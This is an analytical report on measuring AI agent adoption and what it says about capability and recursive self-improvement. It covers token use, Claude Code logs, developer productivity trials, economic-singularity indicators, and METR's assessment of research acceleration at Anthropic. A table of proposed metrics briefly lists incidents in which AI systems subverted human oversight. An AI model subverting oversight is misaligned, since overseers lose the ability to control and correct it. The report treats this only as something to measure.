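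Some companies have rewarded employees with prizes or public rankings for using more tokens, a practice known as "token-maxxing". In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 41% of leaders said they would consider it and 22% opposed it. When pay or prestige depends on token use, a rise in tokens is poor evidence of useful work. IT Brew reports that companies have now mostly abandoned the practice, which could slow the growth in token use without reducing output. Sellers also have an incentive to encourage token use. In *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, Ramp's economist warns that Anthropic's pricing favours heavy token use even where a cheaper option would do.

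The timing of token use may show whether agents work without people. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that agents working around the clock should spread their activity evenly over the week. But Sunday's share of the tokens used by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

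If use were spread evenly across the week, 14.3% of tokens would be used on Sundays. If some tokens came from agents that never stop and the rest followed the weekly pattern of card payments, the Sunday share of 9.8% in late 2025 would mean that such agents used 42% of all tokens. The share of 6.3% the following summer would mean that they used almost none. A fall that steep is hard to believe, so the earlier Sunday share more likely reflects something else, perhaps start-up employees who work at weekends and made up a larger part of AI users then.

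Agents can also do a great deal of work while being active mainly during office hours. An agent that answers customers is busiest when customers write, and a programmer who hands over a two-hour task on Tuesday morning creates agent activity on Tuesday. The Sunday figures are therefore good evidence that agents running day and night don't yet use a large share of tokens at these firms, but weaker evidence about how much work employees delegate.

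Purchases made by agents are a more specific sign of delegation, but they are growing from a very small base. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through the payment company Stripe's wallet for AI agents grew almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, but Stripe didn't publish the amounts. At Uber, agents placed about 500 of roughly 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October, or one in 640,000. An 80-fold increase would raise that to one in 8,000.

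### Logs of agents at work

Developers can see directly how long their agents run and how often people step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It measured the length of turns, the periods when the agent works before it stops or a person interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

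"Longest" here means the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The newsletter Latent Space points out that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, and that nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. So a few users gave Claude Code much longer jobs while most people's use looked the same as before.

The increase in turn length was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The researchers infer that existing models could already work on their own for longer than people let them. Users may have learned to trust the agent or chosen more ambitious projects, and either would lengthen turns without any change in the model.

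After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work, and that new users changed the figure, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The second effect can be large. Suppose that new users produce as many turns as existing users, but only short ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns would then be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, so the 99.9th percentile would fall to what used to be the 99.8th, even though nobody had changed how they worked. A forecaster could avoid this distortion by following people who joined in the same month.

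Counts of human intervention are also easy to misread, because more interruptions don't necessarily mean less trust. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts. New users turn these requests off completely in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in over 40%, which suggests growing trust. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The researchers think this is because beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

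The length of a turn isn't comparable with METR's time horizon, although both are given in minutes and hours. When the study appeared, METR's figure was nearly five hours, while the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure is based on how long tasks take people, and it comes from tests with no interruptions and no real consequences. The length of a turn is the time the agent itself spends. If a new model did the same work twice as fast, its turns would be shorter but its time horizon would stay the same.

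Hours of use have a similar weakness, because people can do other things while an agent runs, or run several agents at once. A later study by Anthropic, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, gives average use as 20 hours a week. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' logged hours at the company were six times employees' hours by August. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the company added up the running time of every agent and its helper agents, and assumed a 40-hour week for people. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents did six times as much work.

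Outsiders can sometimes make such measurements too. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined Claude Code records with activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and also defined a turn as the work between two human inputs. But its data are proprietary and cover the same product. Logs from one product don't cover the use of others, so a firm that moved all its programmers from Claude Code to a rival's agent would disappear from Anthropic's records even if it used agents as much as before.

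## What agent adoption says about capability

Adoption of AI agents can rise while firms catch up with tools that already worked, so even a perfect count of agents would not show when they became good enough to use. How well adoption indicates capability depends on how long firms take to catch up and what they let the agents do.

### The delay between a tool and its use

Past technologies suggest that the delay can be long. Power companies sold electricity from the 1880s, but American factories gained most from it in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt plants that had been designed around steam engines. Computers also took time to raise productivity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the large IT investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only alongside reorganized work, new skills and less centralized decisions.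 Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to stay invisible in productivity data until companies stop using it to cut costs and start building with it.

He and colleagues also measured the delay inside a single software company, under nearly ideal conditions. The company had several hundred engineers and paid for AI coding tools without limiting seats or tokens. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes, usually reviewed by colleagues before they are accepted) per engineer within twelve months. Output barely changed when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began to use AI and kept rising with use, but the company came close to its target only in April 2026, the tenth month.

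This rise could have come from practice or from better models, since Anthropic released three new ones during the study. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each release and, as a check, did the same for August 2025, when no new model came out. The estimated effect for August was as large as those for the real releases. So even with detailed records from one company, they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. Doing so would be much harder for a forecaster who has only a national adoption rate.

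Starting to use the same AI tools raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. A firm with old software may therefore adopt agents late, no matter how good they are.

Cost, trust and regulation can also change adoption while capability stays the same. In McKinsey's survey (Tinkoff et al.), about 20% of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI, so a price cut alone could raise adoption. New laws could lower it. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and are likely to put AI regulation near the top of their agenda.

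### What paying customers reveal

Adoption still provides information that benchmarks lack, because customers try agents on old code, vague instructions and jobs that no computer can score. For this reason Ajeya Cotra, in the interview that Mogensen and Stockton summarize, calls observed productivity the ultimate real-world measure. Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success are 33 times the length of the real research tasks it completes at OpenAI, and 41 times at Google.

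Decisions that cost money if the agent fails are especially informative about capability. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. These organizations are relying on the agents to produce something usable, which a company that merely "uses AI" may not be doing.

Adoption can also precede gains in capability, because revenue pays for later training. According to Understanding AI, annualized revenue across the AI industry reached $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the level a year earlier. Capital spending by five large technology companies was $230 billion in the third quarter, up 118%. Four of the five now spend more on capital than their operations bring in, so they depend partly on outside investors, who are likely to watch revenue closely.

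Extra money has a modest effect on capability, however. On the benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues used to measure efficiency, doubling training compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 2 ≈ 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. A collapse in revenue would matter more, because progress would slow to a little over half its recent pace if compute stopped growing.

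### How many firms, and how much work

The total amount of work that firms hand to agents is a product of three factors:

work handed over = firms using agents × tasks per firm × length of each task

More firms can adopt agents, and give them more tasks, for years without any improvement in the models, but the length of those tasks can't grow for long beyond what agents can finish. The depth of delegation, meaning how much work firms hand over and how little they supervise it, should therefore be a better indicator of capability than the share of firms that use agents.

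In 2026 the number of customers and the amount they spent moved very differently. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic has barely grown since July, according to Understanding AI, but customers who had paid Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much in total a year later. OpenAI's figures show how unevenly use is spread. In July its coding agent, Codex, accounted for 63.3% of the tokens used by enterprise customers, though only 17.3% of enterprise users used it. On average, each of them must have used at least eight times as many tokens as each of the others:

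(63.3 / 17.3) / (36.7 / 82.7) ≈ 8.2

Spending and tokens are only rough measures of the depth of adoption, as explained earlier. The length of the jobs people delegate is a better measure, but it gives only a lower bound on capability. Firms won't keep paying for week-long jobs that agents fail to finish, so widespread delegation of such jobs would be good evidence that agents can do them. If firms delegate only short jobs, the agents may be unable to do longer ones, or the firms may be cautious. Anthropic's logs were evidence of caution, since its models seemed able to work alone for longer than people let them.

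A drop in supervision is harder to interpret, because people may stop checking an agent's work when they run out of time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the AI-written share of pull requests rose to about 90%, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Either trust in the agents or overwork could explain this pattern. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

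Cotra would like AI companies to publish the share of pull requests that AI both writes and reviews, with hardly any human involvement. The figures above allow a rough estimate for this software company. If AI wrote 90% of pull requests and 32% had no human review, then between 22% and 32% were written by AI and not reviewed by a person. But many human reviews were approvals without a comment, and only about 21% of pull requests received a written comment from a person. If silent approvals don't count as reviews, the estimate rises to between 69% and 79%. A company that published this share would have to say whether it counted them.

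### Trials and records of developers' output

Most of the careful evidence on results comes from programming. In February, METR (2026) compared two trials that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. That trial covered 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach, and the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

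The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new ones 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result alone shows a clear speed-up. But if these are 95% intervals and the trials are treated as independent, the returning developers' change from the first trial is a little over two standard errors, which chance would seldom produce.

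METR considers the second result unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made their hours hard to record. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up materially. But the returning developers also had more practice by then, so better models may explain only part of the change.

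He and colleagues avoided this recruitment problem by using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

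Two alternative methods, which compare new users only with people who haven't started yet, give increases of just 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate isn't statistically significant. Both are probably too low, because these methods treat the steep growth of early 2026 as a general trend over time instead of an effect of AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case, so 1.46 is closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

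*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, provides the best evidence that results follow capability. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effects also tracked the dates of major model launches, a link that He and colleagues couldn't establish within one company. Matching can't remove every difference between people who choose an agent and people who don't, but those differences would have to change with each launch to produce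 the same pattern.

### Why more code doesn't mean more profit

The increase shrinks at every later stage of production. Demirer and colleagues found that developers with all three kinds of tool wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and they do this no faster than before.

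The researchers summarize this bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is very low. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, the relationship at one stage would be

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If human work stays at 1 and the amount of code rises from 1 to 2, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. A much better coding agent would then hardly affect the number of releases, so weak growth in releases isn't evidence that agents have stopped improving. An agent that could also take over the review would remove part of the bottleneck, and output could rise quickly.

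User uptake is another bottleneck. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves, such as the programs that McKinsey's respondents built instead of buying.

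Profit comes even later. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organization's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as a year before, though 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity. METR's first trial is a reason to distrust those self-reports. The 37% figure could have stayed flat even if agents improved, because competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers, AI bills can offset the savings, and a yes-or-no question can't capture growth in an existing effect. The last explanation is incomplete, because the share of respondents who called the effect significant and put it at 5% of earnings or more also stayed at about 6%.

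Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that a Stanford study found that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that scaling is hitting limits. The first finding is weak evidence for the second, because we would expect weak returns while people remain the bottleneck, whether or not models keep improving.

### Tests for the whole economy

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology was about to make growth accelerate without limit. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital such as computers and software:

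growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

With an elasticity of substitution above 1, rapidly improving computers raise capital's share of income, α, towards 1. Capital then produces more capital, and growth accelerates. With an elasticity below 1, α falls and slow-growing labour holds output back. An elasticity of 0.25 across the whole economy would therefore rule out such an acceleration. But the estimate comes from software developers using today's tools, and the elasticity could rise if agents learned to do the work that people still do.

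Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching acceleration: an elasticity above 1, faster productivity growth, a rising capital share, a rising ratio of capital to output, a rising share of information capital, and more productivity growth that official accounts miss. In a working version of the article, only the capital share and the share of information capital gave positive results. If those shares kept rising at their past rates, growth would take about a century or longer to reach 20% a year.

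In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a regularly updated set of similar tests, now called the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains that the tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. It leaves out the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because they are hard to track. It also leaves out the capital–output ratio because a highly automated economy might produce ever more from each unit of capital, which makes the ratio's direction unclear.

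For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate the range of values expected if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level, and compare the latest one-year average with that range. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and a value from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

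| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain) and in energy use; capital's share of spending along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest sector |
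| Contradictory | None |

Six of the 12 indicators fall in the mild or strong rows, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But the method deliberately counts older trends as evidence, and both strong readings continue increases that began long before AI agents. Three of the four mild readings, those for equipment, software and electricity, can rise because companies build data centres and write programs, whether or not the investment pays off. Understanding AI puts capital spending by the five technology companies at 2.3% of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026.

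Productivity is closer to what matters. US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, so the latest year was no faster than the recent average. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, after 2.1% in the second quarter (revised from 1.4%).

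Fluctuations of this size in GDP growth could easily obscure an effect of AI. Suppose agents raised output in jobs that produce 3% of GDP by 30%, the same as the increase in software releases. GDP would rise by 0.9%, or 0.45 percentage points a year if the change took two years. That is less than a third of the difference in growth between the second and third quarters, and smaller than the revision to the second-quarter figure.

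Neutral readings are weak evidence against fast growth in capability. If nothing has changed, the tracker rates an indicator neutral about 60% of the time. Suppose fast growth would lower that share only to 55%, because slow adoption and human bottlenecks limit its effect on the indicators. A neutral reading then has a likelihood ratio of 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.92, which lowers a forecaster's probability of fast growth from 50% to 48%.

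An economy could also look ordinary while AI took over most of each job, then change abruptly when it took over the rest. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last one eliminates the need for pilots altogether.

Neutral readings would become more informative if they lasted. Suppose the chance of a neutral reading for output growth after five years were only 10% with fast growth in capability and 60% without it. A neutral reading would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.60 and would lower the probability of fast growth in capability from 50% to 14%.

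## AI agents at work inside AI laboratories

An AI company that uses agents in its own research can get better agents as a result. The agents write the code for experiments, look for cheaper ways to train models, and filter or rewrite training data, so their work can raise the other two indicators, algorithmic efficiency and the quality of synthetic data. Most other firms, such as an insurer that uses agents to handle claims more cheaply, influence later models mainly through what they pay to use existing ones.

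AlphaEvolve, for example, shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. A better Gemini model could in turn help find the next saving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists, examines whether such gains fade or build on one another. Two of the nine, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, explain in a note for METR (2026) that they need to know whether to expect an acceleration so that they can forecast AI capabilities.

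### When the loop sustains itself

The economists' model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, and the speed at which researchers improve it, written Ȧ. It describes each link in the loop by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. (The elasticity of substitution in the previous section measures something else.)

Past discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the loss of easy ideas has mattered more, so steady progress has required more and more research. AI adds another link. Better algorithms raise a model's capability, C, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Progress then accelerates without outside help if

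ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here ε(Ȧ, A) is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The condition assumes a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. If the sum is above 1, the yearly percentage gain in efficiency grows as efficiency grows. If it is below 1, the percentage gain shrinks unless the company adds people or chips.

Fully automating research isn't enough to meet this condition. In this model, automated researchers run out of easy ideas too, so progress could slow down even with no people involved. By contrast, I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

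To estimate the condition, the economists combine the work of people, the work of agents and the compute used for experiments into a single quantity, research effort (R). The condition becomes

return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The economists estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. They put both at roughly threefold a year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For ε(C, A), the effect of better algorithms on capability, they measure capability on the ECI. Among the models in Epoch AI's data, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 more ECI points, and the economists assume that 1% better algorithms have the same effect. They found almost no evidence for estimating ε(R, C), the extra research effort that one more ECI point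 brings.

They calculated how much a gain in capability would have to raise research effort for the loop to sustain itself. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.065 points, so that gain must raise research effort by at least 1%, equivalent to about 15% for a full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

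The economists roughly estimate that each additional point actually raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point.

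A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. With 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59%, which leads to another 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. In general,

total effect = initial effect / (1 − loop gain)

where the loop gain is the left side of the rearranged condition, here 0.59. The same multiplier applies to growth rates. If staff and compute keep growing as before, a loop gain of one half eventually doubles the pace of progress, which then stays at its new level. A company whose progress has doubled may therefore still be well short of a self-sustaining acceleration.

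All the inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only human work. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, a fourfold gain in human work multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, a gain of only 3% per ECI point.

Other changes would strengthen the loop. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. This probably overstates the loop's strength, because estimates with a higher efficiency gain tend to find a smaller effect of compute on capability, so the figure of 0.065 would also have to fall. The economists also expect ε(R, C) to rise as models improve, since the step from GPT-4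 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but may do so soon.

### What could hold the loop back

Experiments need chips as well as ideas. The economists cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If agents made researchers ten times as productive without bringing in more chips, many of the new ideas would have to wait to be tested. It is not known how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. A cheap alternative would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

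Agents may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. If they make that process ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which the economists call a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, and some of those areas have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

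People might also remain the bottleneck because agents lack judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, though this judgement appears to be improving. Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of its own researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better decision in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. However, making one good decision is easier than directing a research programme for months.

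For the wider economy, it matters more which abilities the loop improves. The loop only needs models that are good at improving algorithms. Their skill at this could grow faster and faster while models' ability to run a hospital or negotiate a contract improved at the old pace, perhaps for lack of suitable data. The economists consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they also point out that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a much better general method of learning, which would spread the gains to other abilities.

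### Metrics for automated research

The economists' most basic problem is a lack of data. For example, they found no public figures for how much AI companies spend running agents for research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already proposed metrics that would fill many of these gaps. They argue that benchmarks aren't enough, because most test software engineering and few test how well a system generates research ideas or chooses between them. A high score also doesn't show how much faster research goes once people have to fit the system into their work.

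| Question | Metrics that Chan and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Tests on AI research tasks; randomized trials comparing people and AI |
| How much does it do now? | Staff surveys; use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time |
| How has the organization changed? | Number of researchers; distribution of compute; capital's share of research spending; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
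| Are people still in control? | Later checks of how well oversight worked; incidents in which AI systems subverted it |

Each of these metrics is ambiguous alone, but they are more informative together. Capital's share of spending rises when a company replaces researchers with agents, but also when it buys more chips for training. An expanding company may hire more researchers even while agents take over much of their work. If capital's share rose while the number of researchers stayed flat and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, automation would be a likely cause. Chan and colleagues give an example about safety. If a company lets AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in the AI's work, the two trends together are much more worrying than either alone.

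Several of these metrics would also improve the economists' estimate. In their model, a company that spends efficiently will spend more on the inputs that matter more, so the share of spending on agents indicates how much agents contribute to research. Companies could report headcount, compute and spending fairly easily, while randomized trials would take much more work. Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share it only with auditors or governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

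### Code written by AI

The figures that developers do publish are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of Google's new code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the share at Anthropic is 80%, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of Claude Code. Anthropic's share rose by 75 percentage points in little more than a year but can rise by only another 20, even if agents become far more useful, so it has little value left as an indicator. The measure also gives a line of a routine configuration file the same weight as a line of code for a new training method.

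Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff at first wrote code without AI, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a July note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR inferred from this increase that AI may have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve.

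Whether eight times as much code doubles research output depends on how easily code can replace other work. If the amount of other work stays the same, code and other work have equal weight, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of only one third at the same elasticity, output doubles. But with equal weights and the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found among software developers, output rises by only 26%. It is therefore plausible for research output to more than double only if extra code speeds up research more easily than ordinary software development. That may be true, since researchers can run more experiments with throwaway code that they don't have to publish or maintain.

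Anthropic has also tried to measure automation more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how the models rate the work could also change the percentage.

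Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such dates depend on the assumed curve. A straight line through 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August 2026 reaches 50% in February 2027, while a standard S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026.

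Naam objects that a level has risen while the rate of progress has not. Agents could take over a quarter of the work and do it no faster or better than people did, so finding out whether research has become faster requires measuring the rate of progress itself. Even if agents did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the direct effect would be to make research only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). A larger speed-up would require agents to help with the other 74%.

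### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to do this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

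The data covered much of what Chan and colleagues had asked for. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute used in different kinds of training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on agents and employee surveys. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

The central result is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. That range is a judgement rather than a statistical interval, and most, but not all, of the METR team agreed on the figure of two.

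METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. This makes the result more surprising, because compute normally supplies much of the progress. If compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, everything else, mainly algorithms and data, would have to contribute three times as much as before for total progress to double. METR had thought a clear acceleration was unlikely without a remarkable increase in other inputs, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute.

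Agents are one input that did increase greatly. METR guessed, again with substantial uncertainty, that they account for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, other causes would have raised it to 1.2 and AI would have raised it the rest of the way, making progress about two-thirds faster. METR believes that other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the later growth is better evidence for the feedback loop than the initial change of pace. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and that fully autonomous work contributes less, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

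### Staff polls and missing bottlenecks

Anthropic's employees believe that the effect on their own work is much larger. In informal Slack polls reported by The Indian Express, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. Taken literally, that doubling would be close to the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. At about 15% per ECI point, a doubling of research effort meets the threshold if it comes from a model that scores no more than 4.5 points higher than the previous one (ln 2 / 0.154), which is about four months of progress at the industry's recent pace.

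There are good reasons not to take the twelvefold gain literally. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already objected to the use of a staff survey in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the survey's sample size, its wording and people's poor record of estimating such effects. Anthropic's overall progress has only doubled, probably both because the individual gain was smaller than twelvefold and because most of it is lost between one person's work and the finished model.

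In another note, METR (2026) says that surveys are flawed but cheap, and can address questions that researchers can't study in other ways. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times for early 2026. The difference from Anthropic's figures may reflect better models, more practice or greater enthusiasm, but the surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

METR also looked for the obstacles the economists had described. It found no sign that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously slow Anthropic in the next 12 months. If this is right, it is the most consequential finding, because growth could then accelerate further. But METR isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data came in. The lack of a bottleneck in a company's current work is also weak evidence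 that none would appear at a scale nobody has tried.

### How firm the doubling is

The estimate depends a good deal on how METR calculated it. Other reasonable methods give increases of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

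Any such ratio also depends on the rate of progress in the earlier period. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, as METR considers possible, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. If the true long-run rate were 25% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Much of the recent evidence comes from three models that the public has never used, which METR's report calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Because the growth rate covers only one year, the last few data points strongly influence it. If those models scored higher on the benchmarks than their general ability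 would predict, the estimate would be too high.

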